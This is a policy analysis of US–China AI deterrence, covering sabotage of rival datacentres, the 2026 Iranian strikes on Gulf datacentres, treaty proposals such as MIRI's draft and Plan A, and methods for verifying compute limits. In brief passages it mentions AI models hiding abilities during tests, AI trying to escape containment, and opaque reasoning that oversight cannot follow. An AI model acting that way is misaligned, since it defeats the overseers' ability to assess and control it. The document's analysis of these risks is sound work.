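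MIRI's most serious objection is that success may be worth so much that the threat of failure deters no one. In an illustrative case, success is worth 100 to a country, and a failed project costs it 20 in wasted investment. On average, the project is worth attempting unless sabotage has more than an 83% chance of stopping it. If the rival also threatened to retaliate elsewhere, so that failure would cost 200, a chance of just over 33% would be enough to deter the country. A cautious government might be deterred by a lower chance in both cases. But MIRI expects that countries unable to guarantee failure would turn to broader punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would be much more likely to escalate.

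The RAND commentary also argued that a country that stops its AI project under threat loses the same thing it would lose in an attack, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a country determined to go on. Such a country would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the riskiest methods. If it rejected all demands for transparency, its rivals would also have better evidence of its intentions. These benefits make MAIM more a way to slow and influence the race than to prevent it. Hendrycks and Khoja still predict that, in practice, no state facing such a response would pursue dominance whatever the consequences.

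### Making the threat believable

A country considering sabotage has to worry about retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that American superintelligence was a smaller risk than nuclear war. This undermines Hendrycks and Khoja's argument about the power grid, because if vague American threats protect the grid, they might also protect American datacentres from China.

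Wildeford and Delaney also think existing international norms count against MAIM, because governments treat training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a datacentre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials understand the stakes, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They see a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence against it. That argument might persuade the attacker's own public, but probably not the government whose datacentre was attacked.

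In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tried to estimate whether MAIM would work in practice. Delaney considered the case where the United States leads and China threatens sabotage.

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
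| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |
| All three | About 25% |

Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that this process slows AI development by at least six months. But the second step already includes a delay of that length, so the first two steps alone imply a 42% chance of one. The other 17 percentage points are cases in which China's attacks cause the delay but the United States refuses to back down, and these are probably the most dangerous outcomes. The estimates are one researcher's judgement, and small changes in each would alter the total considerably.

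### When cyberattacks stop working

If a datacentre is hardened enough that cyberattacks cannot slow a rival's project, a government can still spy and complain, or fire missiles, but it has few options in between. Delaney mentions covert physical attacks, such as assassinating leading researchers or hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage grid connections. These would be easier to deny than a missile strike, but the attacker would need people inside the rival's country, and the police might catch them.

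An attacker could not pass off a missile strike as an equipment failure. The victim would usually know who launched it, the public would see the damage, and people would probably die. Kreps and Schneider's survey suggests the public would be more willing to support military retaliation than after a cyberattack. A Chinese strike on the American mainland could also be mistaken for a nuclear attack. Delaney notes that China apparently cannot launch its DF-41 and DF-5B long-range missiles in a way that would show the United States they were not carrying nuclear warheads. Washington would have about half an hour to judge whether the attack was nuclear.

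Better security could therefore make war more likely if countries rely on sabotage to restrain each other. Delaney concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want American datacentres to stay below SL5, so that China can see into them and has an alternative to missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise advise against hardening that a rival might see as a drastic escalation.

Weak security also makes a model easier to steal. Criminals and terrorists might get hold of it as well as a rival country, and poor security would make it harder to contain an AI that was trying to escape. One reply to Wildeford and Delaney's article nevertheless treats easier theft as an advantage, because theft narrows the gap between countries. A country could reduce the risk of theft by guarding its weights closely while leaving the datacentre's power and cooling open to disruption. Its rival could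 then delay the project without being able to copy the model. A company seems unlikely to agree to this voluntarily, especially since criminals could attack the same equipment.

### Why nuclear deterrence is more stable

Under MAD, a government that receives an unclear warning can wait and retaliate later, because some of its nuclear weapons, especially those on submarines, would survive a surprise attack. Under MAIM, a government has to act before its rival succeeds. Mazarr argues that this inverts the logic of MAD, which depended on both sides knowing that a first strike would be futile. He and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

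Waiting to attack can become dangerous. Suppose a rival's success would do a country 100 units of harm, and attacking the rival's project would do the country 30 units because it might start a war. The country thinks there is a 60% chance that the rival is seeking dominance. An attack now would have a 70% chance of stopping the project. If the country waits, it will learn whether the rival is seeking dominance and attack only if necessary, but by then the rival may have hardened its datacentres.

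| Expected cost | A later attack would still work 70% of the time | A later attack would work 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 48 | 48 |
| Wait for proof | 36 | 54 |

Waiting is better if the attack would be just as effective later. If the rival is hardening its datacentres, attacking now is better, even though there is a 40% chance that the rival is not seeking dominance. A government that protects its datacentres for purely defensive reasons could therefore provoke the attack it fears.

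Hendrycks and Khoja find most comparisons with MAD unhelpful. They argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out the sabotage, because a project that keeps breaking down fails either way. They attribute the danger of early attacks to the race itself. Without MAIM, they argue, governments would still fear each other's projects but would have fewer agreed steps to take before going to war. They add that MAIM has to last only some years, until states can move to a system they can verify.

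They are right that rejecting MAIM would not remove the motive for sabotage. Their argument about anonymous attacks is weaker. Gradual escalation can't warn a victim that doesn't know who attacked it, or that mistakes the sabotage for an ordinary fault, because the victim can't tell which red line it has crossed. Their preferred comparison, American action to stop Iran's nuclear programme, isn't reassuring either. Stuxnet was followed by the bombing of 2025 and a wider war in 2026, and Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

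A negotiated settlement could in principle leave both sides better off than a war. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, uses a 1995 theory by political scientist James Fearon to explain why they might fight anyway. One reason is that states hide their true strength and resolve. Another is that a state growing stronger cannot guarantee that it will honour today's bargain later.

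Suppose the two countries are dividing something worth 100. China would have a 40% chance of winning a war today, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, so China can expect 30 from a war. Once the United States has superintelligence, China's chance falls to 5%. The United States could then expect 85 from a war and would have no reason to leave China more than 15. Unless the United States can guarantee that China will still get at least 30 at that point, China does better by fighting now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider preventive war especially plausible when a country cannot credibly promise not to use AI for domination.

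Fearon himself doubts that AI would change the balance of power this much. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to make it safe to launch a first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off any network, and the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. If he is right, China would keep much of its bargaining power and have less reason to attack early. Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its nuclear weapons were about to become useless might still go to war.

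Burdette and Demelash, in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, consider war unlikely overall, but they find that a country would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. On that view, the greater risk may be an American attack on a Chinese project that was catching up, whereas in the usual account of MAIM the weaker country attacks the stronger. The risk is highest if leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, according to a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with little AI of its own, such as Russia, might also choose war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models. They think MAIM would reduce this danger by giving such a country other ways to apply pressure.

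### The strikes on Gulf datacentres

Since 2025 there has been no public case of a state bombing a datacentre to slow a rival's AI research. However, in March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Iran sent drones against American commercial datacentres in the Gulf, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). The drones damaged Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and the sites were still mostly offline in September.

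Amazon then announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of its three UAE zones, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). Its whole Bahrain region was effectively out of service. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) described permanent losses of customer data in both countries. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed to have hit Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

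The damage supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that datacentres are physically vulnerable. It put large sites out of use for more than six months, which is about as long as the American lead over China by many estimates. But Amazon could move customers to other sites and had little reason to hurry repairs in a war zone. A government racing to build superintelligence would probably rebuild faster. It would also keep copies of its model elsewhere, so it would lose chips and time but not the model. And because the United States was already at war with Iran, the strikes are weak evidence of how it would respond to a strike in peacetime.

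The UAE is considering underground datacentres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Burial would protect chips and stored data, but the heat would still have to be released at the surface, through cooling equipment that drones could hit. Almost all the electricity a datacentre uses turns into heat, so a planned AI complex in Abu Dhabi that needs five gigawatts of power would have to release about five gigawatts of heat. An attack could still shut down an underground site, though it would be easier to repair than one above ground.

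Spreading chips across many sites protects a country against losing all of them at once. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of destroying any site it strikes. A country with a single datacentre then has an 80% chance of losing everything. If it divides the same chips among ten sites and the attacker strikes them all, it still loses 80% of them on average, but the chance of losing everything falls to 11%. The attacker also has to launch ten strikes, which would look much more like the start of a war. But training a single model across distant sites is slower and harder to secure.

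Mazarr recommends dispersal and hardening as part of "Resilient Equilibrium", his alternative to MAIM. Under it, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and make their societies better able to withstand AI-enabled attacks. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience and do not try to restrict AI progress.

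Whether resilience is a better choice than MAIM depends largely on how suddenly AI advances. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so that no country suddenly gains an overwhelming advantage. A country could then adapt to its rival's progress without attacking. But if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about an intelligence recursion, even a resilient country could fall hopelessly behind within a year. Resilience would also do little to stop a rival from building a system that nobody could control.

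### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal for a US–Chinese agreement to slow AI, is designed to make sabotage much easier. Each country would put nearly all its datacentres where the other could destroy them. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes American sites in Mongolia, which borders China, and Chinese sites in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other country to keep running. If either country caught the other breaking the agreement, it could withhold the messages and bomb the other's sites.

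This "mutually assured compute destruction" would solve the problem of hardened targets, but it would have to work very fast. Plan A pauses algorithmic progress while the world's compute keeps growing. According to the figures Forethought cites, each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. Compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033, so an explosion that would once have taken a year would take about 15 days. By 2040, after another hundredfold increase, it would take about 14 hours. A country that needed several days to detect cheating and decide how to respond could be too late.

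China might also decide to do nothing if the United States cheats. If China destroys the American datacentres, it can expect to lose its own in Canada, with enormous damage to its economy. It would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, because otherwise the United States could quickly rebuild. Forethought points out that MAD deters attacks because the attacker would suffer so much in return. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage China from enforcing the agreement.

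China would also weaken its position in any race that followed. In Plan A's version of 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's active compute and China has 20%. Both also keep chips in storage, safe from attack. The United States holds 80% of these and China 8%, roughly their shares of compute before the agreement. Destroying the active chips would therefore increase the American advantage from less than 2:1 to 10:1. China would have a good reason to go ahead only if it feared an uncontrolled superintelligence more than an American victory.

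The "continue" messages may be more useful than the bombs because China could withhold them for a few days while it investigated, then resume them if it had made a mistake. This would give China an option between protesting and starting a war, and MAIM has no such option against hardened datacentres. But a country planning to cheat would try to disable the shutdown mechanism in advance, so the chips would need a lock that their owner could not break.

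Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that deliberately vulnerable datacentres could encourage an attack. Nuclear submarines help keep the peace because an enemy cannot destroy them all in a surprise attack, but datacentres in Mongolia would be valuable and easy to hit, and China might prefer to seize them. In a crisis, American leaders who expected to lose them could be tempted to use them to sprint to superintelligence, or to strike the Chinese sites first. Forethought suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from its own datacentres, which would make them harder to defend after a violation but also easier to capture.

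Because people might hesitate to carry out the threat, Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could eventually order the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more believable but leave no one to question a false alarm. If each country's system had a 1% chance per year of attacking by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack within ten years would be 18%.

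## What a treaty would limit

A threat against a rival's AI project works only if both sides know what the project must not do. A compute-slowdown treaty would define this by limiting how much compute can be used to advance AI, or how fast AI capabilities can grow. Neither the United States nor China has accepted such a limit, but independent researchers have written detailed proposals, which differ most in what they restrict.

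### Five possible limits

| Limit on | What it slows | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| The size of a training run | Larger models | Better algorithms, smaller runs, use of existing models |
| The total stock of chips | Training, experiments and everyday use of AI | Better algorithms, and any use of the permitted chips |
| The share of compute used for research | Training and experiments | Service to customers, and more research as total compute grows |
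| The capability of models | Any model above the ceiling, however its developer built it | Cheaper models and more copies below the ceiling |
| Research | Better algorithms and chips | Larger models built with known methods |

Developers would put more effort into whatever a treaty did not limit. A company that could not train larger models would look for better algorithms. A company that could use only 20% of its compute for research could still double its research compute by doubling its chips. If a treaty capped only the number of chips, a company could move some from serving customers to training.

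These gaps matter because AI improves through both larger training runs and better algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. Better algorithms have also cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. Together, these trends have the same effect as increasing compute at least twelvefold every year. Freezing only the size of training runs would still leave a threefold yearly increase, and freezing only algorithms would leave a four- to fivefold one. In practice the two are connected, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms.

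A limit on capability would target the danger most directly. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so a developer might break the limit and find out only afterward. A model might also hide some of its abilities during tests. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability but chose to limit FLOP because officials can count them. They compare this to the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

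### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI published this draft in November 2025. It aims to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. It sets four main rules for training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
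| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of extra training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

The last rule covers models whose weights are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and released the weights of many of them. Governments could not recall those weights, but they could stop anyone from making large improvements to the models.

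Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Countries would have 120 days to move their chips to these sites. Factories could keep making chips under supervision, but the treaty's council could limit their yearly output. This would stop a country from stockpiling chips for a breakout, a secret or open advance past the agreed limits.

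The draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on more powerful or efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, which would make the restrictions easier to enforce. They acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers could still work unnoticed on a completely different approach to AI.

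The United States and China would form the first Executive Council, which could later admit other members. All members would have to agree to any major decision, and each could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

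A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. This rule would probably be the hardest to enforce, because a country leaving in order to race would want to keep its chips. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all of this at once, so they sketch an introduction in five stages:

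1. The two leaders promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and their governments start research on verification, the means by which each party checks that the other is complying.
2. The two countries exchange confidential yearly reports on their most powerful systems and warn each other before large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test the inspections.
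4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers use the extra time to work out how to build superintelligence safely.

The talks and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in 2026 fit the first two stages. But according to the draft, monitoring will become harder as AI improves and chips spread, which is a reason not to introduce the treaty gradually. If AI overtakes the best human researchers in 2027, as some forecasters expect, the governments may not have time for all five stages.

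### How big is 10²⁴ FLOP?

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common way of storing numbers during training. If 40% of those operations are useful, the chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. It would need 2.5 billion seconds, or about 29,000 days, to reach 10²⁴ operations. More chips shorten the time in proportion, as long as the useful share stays at 40%.

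| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 81,000 | 9 hours |

The last row matches Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's datacentre in Inner Mongolia. The 16 chips that anyone could own without monitoring are too slow for most purposes, though not as slow as the table suggests. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit precision, which doubles the chips' speed, and 50% utilisation. Under those assumptions, the 16 chips would need two years.

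A large datacentre could therefore break the limit within a day if its government abandoned the treaty. Breaking the limit would not by itself produce superintelligence, because developers passed 10²⁴ FLOP long ago without producing it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released in August 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁴. Leading American companies seldom publish the size of their largest runs, but these are probably much bigger. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take all 81,000 chips about a year.

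Better algorithms would steadily weaken a fixed limit. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train when the treaty begins will take 3.7 × 10²² FLOP three years later. After five years it will take about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the level where monitoring starts, and someone could legally train it on 16 H100s in three days.

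This may already have happened to some extent. On the same trend, a developer in December 2026 could match DeepSeek-V3 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, well within the limit. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research to avoid this. They call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make a limit on training last.

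Their draft controls the training of new models but mostly leaves people free to use old ones, because in August 2025 existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. METR's November 2026 estimate that most of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from AI suggests that existing models now can. A treaty signed now would also have to stop people from using them for forbidden research, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would require more intrusive monitoring.

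Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would have other drawbacks. The world would lose some benefits of better AI, and the United States would give up its lead. AI companies and financial markets would suffer, inspections might reveal secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over researchers and datacentres. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is much lower could reasonably decide that the treaty isn't worth it.

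### The terms of Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. Unlike MIRI's draft, Plan A lets AI improve throughout most of the agreement. In the scenario, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Both governments would first declare where their chips are and halt new training while they negotiate. They would jointly control new chips by telling designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and manufacturers such as TSMC, to supply only licensed customers. They would also move existing chips into audited datacentres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls these datacentres "whitesites" and reports an estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

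Companies then resume training under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s, the countries hold the ceiling at AI roughly as good as the best human experts in every profession. Large numbers of these systems work on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. The countries allow superintelligence only after they are confident that researchers have solved alignment.

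Companies would also have to publish how they train their models, including their algorithms and safety methods, while customers would keep some privacy. This could help rivals catch up and outsiders spot dangerous practices. But the plan advises against publishing the weights of frontier models, because a secret project could use them and anyone could remove their safeguards. Publishing weights is an important part of Chinese developers' strategy, and they would have to stop doing so for frontier models.

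Plan A restricts how capable AI may become much more than how widely people may use it, so most people living through it would hardly call it a slowdown. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes a fictional 2030s in which AI workers multiply as fast as factories can make chips and robots. Governments eventually worry about this growth and use tradable permits for compute and robots to limit it to about one doubling of the economy per year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans in the scenario have jobs.

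Kokotajlo suggests that the United States could first take a simpler step and require AI companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and at most 20% for research. If a company with a million chips now used 600,000 for research, the rule would cut that to 200,000. The company could return to 600,000 by tripling its total number of chips, so the rule would slow research only while chips remained scarce.

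Plan A is vague about how the two governments would settle disputes. In its scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method because safety tests before release would not cover what a model learned later. Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents shout at and threaten each other until Xi accepts a ban that applies to both countries.

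The forum critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that a treaty should replace this kind of bargaining with agreed procedures, especially when each country can destroy the other's datacentres. One of the plan's writers replied that bargaining with full knowledge of each other's research would still be better than the present situation. That is probably true, but MIRI's draft handles disagreement better because inspectors from both countries must approve a monitored run before it goes ahead. Plan A could adopt the same rule for new training methods, although a government might then block a safe method just because it helped the other side's companies.

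The same critique raises concerns about the loss of privacy. Under Plan A, only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, less than 1% of today's AI compute, could serve customers with a full guarantee that nobody keeps records of their requests. Up to 100 million more could offer a weaker guarantee. According to the reply, the plan would still work even if much more use were private.

### The case for a longer shutdown

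Plan S, the stricter alternative in *AI 2040*, would stop developers from creating more capable models but let people keep using existing ones. Kokotajlo thinks AI would still change the world about as much as the internet did, because businesses have barely begun to explore what current models can do.

He prefers Plan A mainly because he expects any treaty to collapse eventually. If a shutdown ended after ten years with little progress on alignment, the race would resume and the main danger would remain. He doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but thinks it plausible that a billion trustworthy, human-level AI systems could do it in a few years. Plan A also lets the public projects stay ahead of any secret one, whereas under a shutdown a secret project might eventually overtake everyone.

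MIRI's draft rejects relying on AI to solve alignment, the unsolved problem that makes AI hard to trust. The first systems able to do the research might not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous if they were untrustworthy.

The record of past treaties does not clearly favour Plan A either. Astral Codex Ten cites the START nuclear treaties, which lasted about three decades, and the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, which barely lasted two years. An AI treaty that lasted as long as START would leave plenty of time for a long shutdown, but one that ended as quickly as the Iran agreement would be over before Plan A had achieved much.

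*Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)* quotes the plan's concession that people should prefer Plan S if they expect a treaty to last and doubt that more capable AI would help much with safety. In the quoted passages, the preferred version of Plan S is also temporary, with countries stopping first, planning for several years, and then resuming. Kokotajlo wrote in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A."

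### Limiting chips instead of algorithms

Forethought suggests starting instead by stopping the construction of datacentres and chip factories, while letting algorithms improve slowly. This is meant to avoid the much faster race that could follow Plan A's collapse, because countries would still need years to build more chips if this treaty collapsed. They could also change course later by building datacentres, whereas a country that had already built them would be very reluctant to destroy them. Forethought acknowledges that better algorithms would be more likely than better chips to leak to secret projects.

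A participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement favours a similar "Plan A*", with heavy restrictions on the supply of chips, and guesses that it could often buy 15 to 30 years. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with a version that banned new datacentres. But he gave several reasons for preferring his own:

- Governments can destroy chips, but they cannot make people forget an algorithm.
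- New algorithms may be riskier than larger versions of familiar models. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words that people can read, while a more efficient design might reason in a form that nobody understands.
- Safer methods may need more compute. If a safe design needed ten times as much, a country with plenty of chips could afford it more easily.

According to *Executive summary*, Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's writers, said that building more datacentres makes sense only if secret projects are a serious threat, verification is reliable, and each country can count on the other's new compute being destroyed if the agreement fails. The last condition looks especially doubtful, because a country that enforced the agreement would expect to lose its own datacentres too. By Larsen's test, the case for capping chips is therefore stronger, at least until governments have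 shown that they can reliably shut down each other's chips.

A cap on chips would not prevent a sudden breakthrough that let a small cluster train a dangerous model. One critic in the announcement's discussion wants to make it a serious crime to share advanced AI research outside a group of vetted experts. Kokotajlo replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Secrecy might keep a dangerous method from terrorists and small companies, but it would not stop the United States and China, the two countries most able to exploit it. Another participant noted that if officials in both countries learned of such a breakthrough, each government could use it secretly.

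### Safety measures without caps

The two governments could also reduce some risks without limiting AI development. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that a binding agreement is probably impossible for now. Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does.

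The two sides would share warnings about new threats and ways to test models for dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens or escaping human control. Some of this knowledge could help a rival build better AI, so officials would have to choose carefully what to share. Sheehan thinks a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. American officials could also learn from China's experience with compulsory registration and testing of models.

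Talks would show each government how seriously the other takes the risks. Officials could not take the other side's statements on trust, but detailed technical discussion would reveal whether it had thought carefully about a danger. This could correct the assumption that a rival is ignoring safety altogether. Sheehan opposes trading looser chip controls for Chinese promises on safety, because he doubts that a government would do safety work well if it saw the work only as a concession.

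This approach is much easier to start than a treaty, but it would leave both countries free to race and could strengthen their incentive to do so. In the earlier worked example, suppose shared safety methods cut the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 20% when one country races alone, and from 40% to 30% when both race. Each country's payoff from mutual racing rises from −10 to 5. But the payoff from racing alone rises from 40 to 60, which is more than the 50 from mutual restraint, so a later agreement to stop racing would be harder to keep.

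Even if no such agreement is available, the safety gains are worth having. Sheehan accepts that parallel measures may be insufficient and treats binding agreements as a possible bonus. IFP, an American think tank, would go a little further and use the US–China talks to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability. It also wants the two countries to start preparing verification measures now so they could adopt firmer limits later.

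## How compliance would be checked

A limit on AI development is worth accepting only if each country can tell whether the other is keeping to it. Chips are easier to count than algorithms or data, so inspectors could follow them from the factory to the buyer and the datacentre, then check what they compute.

| Stage | What it can prove | What it misses | Available in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
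| Production records | How many chips a factory made, and for which customer | Front companies and secret factories | The records exist, but joint audits need an agreement |
| Sales records | Who first bought the chips | Resale and smuggling | Yes, with large gaps |
| Power and satellite evidence | Where large datacentres are, and roughly how many chips they could run | Small sites, and what the chips are doing | Yes |
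| Inspection | How many chips are at a declared site | Undeclared sites, and what the chips are doing | Yes, if governments allow access |
| Checks on computation | Whether the chips did only the work their owner declared | Chips at undeclared sites | No |

### From the factory to the datacentre

Under Plan A, auditors from both countries would work in the chip factories and make sure new chips went only to licensed customers. Astral Codex Ten calls this part easy, because the few companies involved are in the United States, China or countries that depend on them. But even if the chips are counted correctly, the buyers may not be who they claim to be. According to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced dies (the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing) made by TSMC.

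Sales records are even less reliable, because the first buyer may resell the chips. Federal investigators allege that a businessman used a Houston shell company to buy thousands of Nvidia chips from Lenovo for a smuggling scheme, The Wire China reported. Court documents did not indicate that Lenovo took part. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth only $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. Epoch AI, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), found evidence in indictments and news reports that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or reached China illegally by the end of 2025, and much smuggling leaves no such evidence.

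A datacentre is harder to hide than a shipment of chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI finds American sites by combining satellite images with building permits and other local documents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as one of several ways to monitor an agreement. Satellite images work best for large sites. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, 150,000 H100s need roughly 200 megawatts. A single site that size would be conspicuous, but if the chips were split among forty sites of five megawatts each, those sites could pass for ordinary industrial buildings.

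Partly for this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret datacentres. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so a cheat may not need a large building.

Inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit each declared site, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. They could also check a chip's location remotely by timing its replies to signals from servers in known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip signs each reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could use another machine to reply from a false location. This method therefore needs new chips or an added processor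 that resists tampering better than current chips do.

### Checking what the chips compute

Counting chips doesn't show whether they are serving customers or training a forbidden model. One way to check is compute accounting, in which the owner declares everything the chips did and shows that too little chip time is left for a violation. In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm 95% of that time, 360,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, that is enough for about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or half the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. Two such sites working together could therefore reach the limit within a month. Enforcing a limit that low requires very precise accounting.

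Inspectors could confirm a declaration by rerunning part of the work and comparing the results. Neither country would hand its models to a datacentre the other controlled, so the rerun would need a datacentre that both trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Inspectors could instead try to recognise training from its power use, but an owner with a state's resources could disguise it.

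Limits on data traffic look more promising. Suppose 128 chips can exchange data quickly with each other but send only one megabyte per second to the outside. This is plenty for text, since even 100,000 words per second would be less than a megabyte. But chips training one model across different sites must keep sharing their changes to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights stored at two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes and would take more than two days. Developers can compress these exchanges or make them less often, so inspectors would have to tighten the limit as distributed training improved.

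Another option is to attach a secure processor to each chip. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory to be compared with the declared work, or control which other chips that chip communicates with. The device could destroy the chip if someone tampered with its enclosure. Researchers call this family of devices flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG.

| Option | Hardware needed | Scher and Thiergart's estimate in November 2024 |
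|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Ordinary equipment | Ready immediately |
| Location checks | New chips or an added processor | Needs better chip security first |
| Limits on data traffic | Minor changes to existing equipment | Probably feasible with existing technology |
| One version of FlexHEG | A device fitted to existing chips | Under two years to design and test, then time to install |
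| Running work again | A datacentre both countries trust | Development must start early |
| AI models that refuse to help break agreements | None | A few years of research for models of that time |

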